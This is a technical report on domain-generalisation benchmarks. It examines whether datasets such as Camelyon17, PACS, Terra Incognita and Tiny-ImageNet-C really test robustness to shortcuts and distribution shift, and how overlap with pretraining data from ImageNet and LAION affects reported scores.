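Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line, which by their criterion makes them poor tests of robustness to shortcuts. The table combines figures for individual datasets from Miller and colleagues and from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), a follow-up in which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset.

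| Test data | Correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colours reversed | Shortcut reverses by design | Yes |
| FMoW, later years | 0.99 | No |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.94 with pretraining, 0.73 without | No, though less clearly without pretraining |
| Terra Incognita, one new location | 0.89 | No |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | Probably not |
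| CivilComments, all test comments together | Positive | No |
| Camelyon17, the WILDS test hospital | No clear line | Uncertain |
| Camelyon17, two other hospitals | Positive | No |

The conclusion about PACS is tentative because a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, enough for some models to change order. The conclusion about CivilComments applies to average accuracy, whereas WILDS scores models on the worst group. According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that shortcuts were a concern in CivilComments.

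The two rows for Camelyon17 describe different hospitals, so they do not necessarily conflict. In the follow-up, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested on hospitals with 129,838 and 146,722 patches. The WILDS test and validation hospitals have far fewer, so the researchers must have tested on two of the WILDS training hospitals. Whether Camelyon17 passes may therefore depend on which hospital researchers leave out.

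Colored MNIST passes because its makers controlled the shortcut. In the version that *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) uses, colour agrees with the label in two environments, at strengths of 90% and 80%, and the association is reversed in a third. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for similar cases in real data by finding natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic can quickly change which patients a hospital sees, and so break associations that held for years.

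High scores on Rotated MNIST, Tiny-ImageNet-C and FEMNIST are weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts, because none of these benchmarks deliberately reverses one. In Rotated MNIST, the angle is almost unrelated to the digit, so there is no association to reverse. Tiny-ImageNet-C applies every corruption to the same photographs, so the type of noise is no clue to the object. The photographs may well contain shortcuts, such as grass behind a cow, but fog or blur leaves the cow on the grass. FEMNIST's new writers change the style of the characters and slightly change their proportions.

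### Inverse correlations in real data

How often researchers find an inverse correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance on real datasets depends partly on which models they test. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such correlations on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier researchers missed them because the models in those studies were too similar.

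The Camelyon17 experiment started with ten networks that the WILDS team had trained from different random starting points. Only the last layer of each was retrained, using ten new random seeds and between one and ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 models. In most groups of models that shared a frozen network, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the test hospital.

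The pattern was sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot, because in-distribution accuracy varied so little. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 final layers together, with a penalty that pushed them to use different features:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's representation of patch $x$. The gradient of classifier $g_i$ shows which features most affect its prediction, and the penalty grows as two classifiers' gradients become more similar. Some of the resulting models did better at the test hospital and worse at familiar hospitals than any model from ordinary training. Test accuracy first rose and then fell as in-distribution accuracy increased across the full range of models.

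Teney and colleagues also made the inverse pattern disappear by keeping only ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotting all ten frozen networks together. The points then formed a vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different test accuracy. An earlier large study had found the same vertical line and reported no trade-off. Accuracy at the test hospital varies so much between frozen networks that it hides the smaller trend within each group.

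The Camelyon17 experiment shows that better models can exist than the ones training usually produces, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them. The experiment used a penalty designed to find unusual solutions, and it trained only the last layer. The evidence from the other five datasets is closer to normal practice because Teney and colleagues used standard methods, with ten seeds for each, and recorded accuracy after every epoch. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird, and on a dataset of research papers from different years, the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was often a poor choice for the shifted data.

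Choosing checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy, as one of DomainBed's model-selection rules requires, would discard the models that do best after a shift of this kind. A study that reports only the selected models will therefore contain little evidence of a trade-off.

### Subsets that the average hides

Teney and colleagues showed that pooling different models can hide an inverse correlation, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for inverse correlations hidden by pooling different test examples. A method could raise average accuracy by improving on most images while getting worse on a minority.

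Their procedure, OODSelect, starts with a table that records which models classify which test examples correctly. Each example receives a weight between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}},\text{acc}_{\text{out}}^{\,w}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j w_j\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the correlation, over all models, between in-distribution accuracy and weighted accuracy on the test examples, both on the probit scale. The second keeps the total weight near the chosen subset size $S$. The optimisation therefore directly selects examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. The table gives the largest subset of each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

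| Test data | Test examples | Largest subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, larger hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, smaller hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
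| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, it is 0.89 over the whole test set and −0.77 in a subset of 1,000 photographs.

A search like this will find a negative correlation by chance if it has enough examples to choose from, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used one group of models to select the examples and another to measure the correlation. A correlation that was only noise in the first group should not appear in the second. The negative correlation did appear in the second group, and on the chest X-rays it persisted in weaker form even when the two groups contained different types of network. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full data, so the smaller sample size does not explain the effect.

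These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show what the subsets contain. The subsets may consist of mislabelled examples. On a task with two classes, a model that classifies 90% of patches correctly would score about 10% on mislabelled ones, and a model that classifies 80% correctly would score about 20%. Plotting accuracy on mislabelled examples against overall accuracy would therefore give an almost perfect inverse line, for new models as well as old.

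Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the examples models most often get wrong have a correlation near zero, so their method doesn't merely find difficult or mislabelled cases. This is only partly reassuring, because there can't be much of a trend across models on an example that nearly all of them get wrong. Their results for models that match images to text are better evidence against wrong labels as the main cause, since wrong labels should have penalised the better models here too. Without training on these tasks, the models with higher accuracy on the original environments also did better on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17.

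A subset's size can also overstate how many images better models do worse on. Suppose a subset has 1,000 images, and every model gets 810 of the first 900 right. On the last 100, a weaker model gets 60 right and a stronger one gets 40, so their accuracies on the whole subset are 87% and 85%. With many models along the same trend, the correlation could be close to −1, even though better models do worse on only a tenth of the images. The search has to fill the subset to a fixed size, so it can add images that make little difference to the trend, and the 77% for chest X-rays is therefore not the share of patients for whom better models are worse.

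The subsets have some recognisable content. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the rejected ones include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Among the chest X-rays, conditions affecting the lining of the lungs make up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to describe the subset. Language and vision models produced unreliable descriptions. For example, one description for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

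These checks used new models on the same examples. A stricter test would define a subset by a rule, such as infrared pictures of partly hidden animals, and check whether the inverse correlation appears in new images that fit the rule. Without such a rule, it is also hard to know which patients or animals a model will fail on. The evidence supports the conference abstract's claim that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of aggregation better than the preprint's claim that it "often" is.

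### Should a benchmark reward whatever works?

A hospital that wants the most accurate classifier may see nothing wrong with a test that ranks the shortcut model first. If the shortcut is right 80% of the time at the hospitals where the classifier will run, a model that uses it will get more diagnoses right than one that relies only on a feature that is right 75% of the time. On this view, a correlation that holds wherever people use the model is useful information, whatever its cause.

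Evidence from tables of survey data supports this view. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nastl and Hardt found in 2024 that models using every available feature consistently did better in new environments than models restricted to features thought to cause the outcome. Machlanski and colleagues do not dispute the scores, but they point out that many of the other features had almost the same relation to the outcome in every environment, so there was no reason to discard them. For some of the supposed causes, such as place of birth in a dataset on income, the relation changed a great deal.

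Machlanski and colleagues then generated data in which they could control the change, with one causal feature $x$ and several other features $r$:

$$y=ax+s\,b^{\top}r+\text{noise}.$$

Both models were trained with $s=1$. The model with all the features did better when $s$ was also 1 in the test, and the model with only $x$ did better when $s$ was −1. Neither result shows that one model is better in general. A non-causal feature can also be very reliable, as symptoms are for diagnosing an illness, and discarding it would make a classifier worse.

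Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues object that a correlation can hold in most places and still harm particular people. If an association between occupation and gender is common in both the training and the test data, a system that relies on it will score well on average but harm people who do not fit it. Testing in new environments would not reveal this if they share the same bias. A benchmark meant to reflect ordinary use can address the objection by also scoring the affected groups separately, as CivilComments does, if its makers know which groups to check.

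The two positions suit different purposes. To predict how accurate a classifier will be in use, researchers need test environments like those where it will run, and they should keep any feature that works there. To find out whether a training method removes a particular shortcut, they need a test in which the shortcut fails badly, even if it rarely does. A method can pass that test and still be the wrong choice for ordinary use.

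Which model is better on average depends on how often the shortcut fails. In the example at the start, the combined model scores 92.6% where the shortcut works as in training and 20.6% where it reverses. If these were the only two kinds of hospital, the combined model would have the higher average until the shortcut reversed at about 24% of hospitals. The stable model would have the higher worst-hospital accuracy if the shortcut reversed at even one.

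A single test environment cannot show how common reversals are, and it tests only one strength of shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that testing at one strength can make models look more or less robust than they are. Testing at several would show the strength at which two models swap ranks, as the table of shortcut accuracies does for the stable and combined models. Varying the strength is easy with Colored MNIST, where researchers choose how often colour matches the label, but much harder with hospital data.

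## Are the test environments still new to pretrained models?

The test environments are often not new to a pretrained model, because a benchmark's split only keeps them out of the benchmark's own training set. Most image classifiers now start from weights pretrained on a much larger collection, such as ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs or the hundreds of millions of captioned web images used to train CLIP. That collection may contain images of the same kind as the test images, or the test images themselves.

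An environment that is absent from the benchmark's training data can still appear in the pretraining data. Domain generalisation then becomes more like a subpopulation shift. In their survey, Yu and colleagues list both pretraining and model selection on the test environment as ways for information about the test data to leak into a model.

### Tiny-ImageNet-C and ImageNet

All 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet-C come from ImageNet, and Zhang et al. and Gupta et al. both start from a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise them. Only the small image size and the corruptions are new to the network.

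It is unclear whether the 10,000 photographs that were corrupted to make Tiny-ImageNet-C's test set are also in ImageNet's training set. There are 50 per class, as in ImageNet's validation set, but this doesn't prove that they come from there. Comparing them with ImageNet's training images would settle the question.

If the test photographs do come from the training set, the network has already been trained on each one undamaged, at full size and with its correct label. Its score would then partly measure whether it can recognise a familiar picture through noise or fog. Methods that start from the same weights would share this advantage, but perhaps not equally, since a method that changes the weights less may preserve more of what the network learned from those photographs.

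If Tiny-ImageNet-C's test images come from ImageNet's validation set, their overlap with ImageNet's training set is probably small. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 2.67% of ImageNet's validation images have a near duplicate in its training set. If duplicates are as common in Tiny-ImageNet-C's 200 classes, they could raise accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

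### Copies of the test images, or the same style?

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers study open versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch have a near duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy is about 35% on drawings with no close match among its training images and up to 69% on those with a near copy.

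To find out how much the close matches matter, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity $s(t,x)$ of a test image $t$ and a training image $x$ by the cosine of the angle between CLIP's representations of the two. They then deleted every web image $x$ for which

$$s(t,x)>\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,x')$$

for at least one test image $t$. The remaining web images are no closer to any test image than ImageNet's training photographs are.

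| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| 201 million, from LAION and ImageNet | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without the 8.3 million closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without the 5.7 million closest to ImageNet-R | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without the 12.4 million closest to any of six test sets | 44.1 | 67.9 |

A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP still gets 44.8% without the close matches, so those matches explain only a small part of its lead.

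But the deletion removed only the closest matches, and at least 6.4% of the remaining images were paintings, drawings or other renditions. A year later, many of the same researchers tested the effect of removing a whole style. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the other web images. They kept only the images classified with high confidence, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

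| Training images for CLIP | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| The same number, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP is trained without renditions such as sketches and paintings, its accuracy on them falls by more than half, while its accuracy on natural images hardly changes. The total number of training images stays the same, so this is strong evidence that CLIP needed many sketches and paintings in training, though not copies of the test sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new environments.

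That wording is too strong for their own results. They found that a model trained on more natural images needs fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what it learns from photographs carries over. The loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs alone would not remove it, though commercial models train on far more images.

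The experiment covers only the shift from photographs to renditions, which none of the four benchmarks in this report tests. An equivalent experiment for Tiny-ImageNet-C would remove every blurred, noisy or foggy picture from the pretraining data. That would be harder, because many ordinary photographs are slightly blurred or noisy, and someone would have to decide how blurred or noisy a picture must be to be removed.

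### Does pretraining change which method wins?

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* argues that an overlap between the pretraining and test data does not cancel out when all methods start from the same weights, because a method can gain simply by making better use of those weights. The paper compares two ways of training a ResNet-50 pretrained on labeled ImageNet images. Linear probing trains only the last layer and keeps the pretrained features fixed, while fine-tuning updates the whole network. The distance in the table measures how far each test environment's images are from ImageNet's, using features from a neural network.

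| Test environment | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Training on the benchmark's own environments helps a great deal when the images are very different from ImageNet's. When they are similar, this training is useful only for fitting a new last layer, and updating the other layers lowers accuracy. A high score on Office-Home's photographs is therefore mostly evidence about ImageNet pretraining.

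The paper calls this "leakage", but the comparison shows only that the test images resemble pretraining images, not that they are copies. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features, which would produce the same pattern even if the pretraining data contained no test images.

Its remedy is to train from scratch or to use self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. With self-supervised weights, linear probing no longer beats fine-tuning. But these weights are learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so any overlap with the test images remains.

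The rankings of ten methods changed under the new protocol. RSC rose from seventh place to second, and Fishr, which penalises differences in gradients between environments, fell from third to eighth with a ResNet-50. The ranking with ordinary labelled pretraining correlated at 0.26 with the ranking of models trained from scratch, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for two kinds of self-supervised pretraining. The paper presents this as evidence that self-supervised weights give a more accurate ranking.

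Ten methods are too few to establish that. With ten items, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and none of the three does. Some places also depend on tiny differences. With self-supervised vision transformers, the methods in second to seventh place are within 0.4 points of each other. The new protocol also changed the test environments on two datasets and the number of settings tried, so pretraining is not the only difference.

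The result for SWAD is more convincing. SWAD averages a network's weights over part of its training, and it came first whether the network was pretrained with labels, pretrained by self-supervision or not pretrained at all. Its average lead over ERM was 3.3 points with either kind of pretrained ResNet-50 and 2.0 points with the vision transformer. Because SWAD led from such different starting points, its advantage is unlikely to come from overlap between ImageNet and the test data.

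### Images that pretraining covers poorly

Average scores can hide a weakness on the images that pretraining covers least. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) looked for it by splitting the test images of five DomainBed datasets according to how well CLIP already matched them with their labels. For an image $I$ and a caption $T$ that names its correct class, the alignment score is

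$$\frac{\langle f_I(I),f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks before any fine-tuning. The score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the similarity of the test image to its closest match in LAION-400M did. A similar picture in the pretraining data is of little use if CLIP did not learn to connect it with the right word.

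Teterwak and colleagues set the boundary between the two groups at 0.21. They dropped images that scored below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, or above 0.4, where the picture often contained the object's name in writing. CLIPood and MIRO with MPA keep the fine-tuned model close to CLIP and average its weights.

| Model | Five datasets, well aligned | Five datasets, poorly aligned | Terra Incognita, well aligned | Terra Incognita, poorly aligned |
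|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 79.0 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 4.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 24.9 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 63.5 | 19.9 |
| Trained with labels from the test environment too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.4 | 83.2 |

Accuracy is much lower on poorly aligned images, partly because they are harder to classify. CLIP labels an image by choosing the caption with the highest alignment, so the split largely separates images that are easy for CLIP from images that are hard for it. Even with labels from the test environment, accuracy is 15 points lower on the poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues call these images "out-of-pretraining", which is misleading because nobody checked that they were absent from the pretraining data.

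The distance from the last row is a fairer measure. For CLIPood, it is 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Much of that distance comes from Terra Incognita's wildlife photographs. Over the other four datasets, the distances are only 0.4 and 7.6 points, so pretraining almost solves the well-aligned part of those datasets. Unfamiliar locations are still a problem for wildlife cameras.

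CLIPood beats ERM by 10 points even on poorly aligned images, so the specialised methods do not rely only on images that CLIP already handles well. But ERM does worse than CLIP without any fine-tuning on both well-aligned and poorly aligned images, so a large gain over ERM may partly come from avoiding the damage that fine-tuning does.

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure novelty directly. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, scoring each for how far its images and class names are from ImageNet's. CLIP did worse on less familiar datasets, with a correlation of −0.76 between the score and performance. The correlation was −0.61 for the class-name part of the score alone and only −0.10 for the image part. New classes therefore seem to matter more than new styles in this test, and the four benchmarks in this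 report keep the classes fixed.

Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, because retraining it without such images would cost too much. They trained it to give DomainNet's pictures the same representation as random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images. Compared with ordinary training alone, this reduced average accuracy on DomainNet's six environments from 51.3% to 42.2%, but it also reduced accuracy on the 33 other datasets from 49.7% to 45.5%. The model was therefore damaged more generally, and it still recognised 53.0% of DomainNet's clip art, so it is not a reliable substitute for a CLIP model trained without such images.

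### LAION-C and distortions that are rare on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on web-scale data. Blur, noise and JPEG damage are common in web images, and a search of LAION easily finds pictures that resemble each family of corruption. A good ImageNet-C score may therefore show only that the model has seen such damage before. The same argument applies to Tiny-ImageNet-C.

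Li and colleagues designed six distortions too artificial to be common online and applied them to ImageNet validation photographs at five strengths. They tested 58 vision models and 19 students. Both groups chose among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose.

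The accuracies below are for one large vision transformer, before and after training on 336,000 images with these distortions. The last column compares the best model with the best person.

| Distortion | What it does | Before | After | Best model against best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 | Similar |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | Similar, but people lead at full strength |
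| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 | Similar |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 | Model well ahead |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | Model well ahead |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with patches of other images | 24.6 | 67.4 | Model well ahead |

The high scores after training show that most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the object. Without this check, low accuracy might just mean that the distortions had removed that information.

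There is good but indirect evidence that LAION-C is newer to the models than ImageNet-C. Models score lower on LAION-C and differ more from one another, but harder distortions would have that effect even if they were familiar. Better evidence is that the LAION image collection is farther from LAION-C than from ImageNet-C, at distances of about 70 and 40. Neither measure proves that the distortions are absent from the web, where photo mosaics and glitch art exist.

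The comparison with people somewhat favours the models, because it compares the best of 58 models with the best of only 19 people, who had limited time. But it includes no vision model newer than about 2024, so current models may do better. Models and people also tend to make different mistakes. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use background pixels and other clues that people ignore.

The result complicates the argument that web-scale training only makes tests familiar. If these distortions are rare online, the best models are robust to some that they have hardly seen. But LAION-C may become familiar, since a published benchmark can end up in later training data. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis.

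### Which benchmarks are least exposed?

Exposure to the test environments depends as much on the model's starting weights as on the benchmark. Direct measurements for these benchmarks are lacking, so the table gives a rough assessment based mainly on what the images show.

| Benchmark | Common starting point | What pretraining may already cover |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST and FEMNIST | Small network trained from scratch | Nothing |
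| RxRx1 | ImageNet | Very little of use for treated cells |
| Camelyon17 | From scratch, ImageNet or CLIP | Nothing from scratch; perhaps some stained tissue with CLIP |
| iWildCam | ImageNet or CLIP | Many of the animals, but seldom as wildlife cameras show them |
| FMoW | ImageNet or CLIP | With CLIP, perhaps satellite images from the test years |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet | All 200 classes, and possibly the test photographs |

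Rotated MNIST and FEMNIST are the cleanest tests of new environments when the model is a small network trained from scratch, despite their other limits. Pretraining on MNIST would make FEMNIST a less clean test, because both datasets come from NIST's handwriting collections and may share writers.

RxRx1 is probably the least covered by pretraining data of the photographic and microscope datasets. Web pages contain pictures of cells, but their captions would rarely say which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells had received.

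Camelyon17 is harder to judge. The original WILDS network starts from random weights, so the test hospital is new to it. CLIP's 96.0% accuracy at that hospital could come from better general features or from images of stained tissue in its training data, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without access to those data. A model pretrained on public pathology slides would need a closer check, because Camelyon17's slides are public and could be among them.

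CLIP's poor scores on iWildCam and FMoW without fine-tuning suggest that it learned little about either task in pretraining. But FMoW's test images date from 2016 and 2017, several years before OpenAI trained CLIP, so they don't test how CLIP handles images taken after its pretraining.

Newer test images would not fully solve this. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested forecasting models on time series recorded after the models were built. The largest advantage was limited to one model's family and occurred on the kind of data that made up most of that model's pretraining. Although the series were new, pretraining had already covered similar data. The paper recommends holding out whole domains as well as dates, which is possible only if developers disclose their pretraining data.

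Among the text datasets in WILDS, Py150 probably has the highest risk that its test data appeared in pretraining. Its test repositories are public, and code models train on large amounts of public code, so a model may have trained on the exact lines it has to complete. The Amazon dataset carries a similar risk because its product reviews are public, and the star rating the model has to predict often appears beside the text.

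### Is broad pretraining a legitimate route to robustness?

Someone who needs a classifier that works can reasonably use a model that has already been trained on many hospitals, cameras or kinds of blur. Collecting more varied data is an old way to cope with distribution shift, and the results of Taori and colleagues support it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* likewise recommends the strongest available weights when the aim is high test performance. It restricts pretraining only when the aim is to compare how well methods generalise from the benchmark's training environments.

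The main problem with relying on pretraining is that it may cover a benchmark built from web photographs much better than the images the model will be used on. A classifier with CLIPood's accuracies of 84.7% on well-aligned images and 57.1% on poorly aligned ones would score about 82% on a benchmark where 90% of the images are well aligned. It would score about 65% in a setting where only 30% are.
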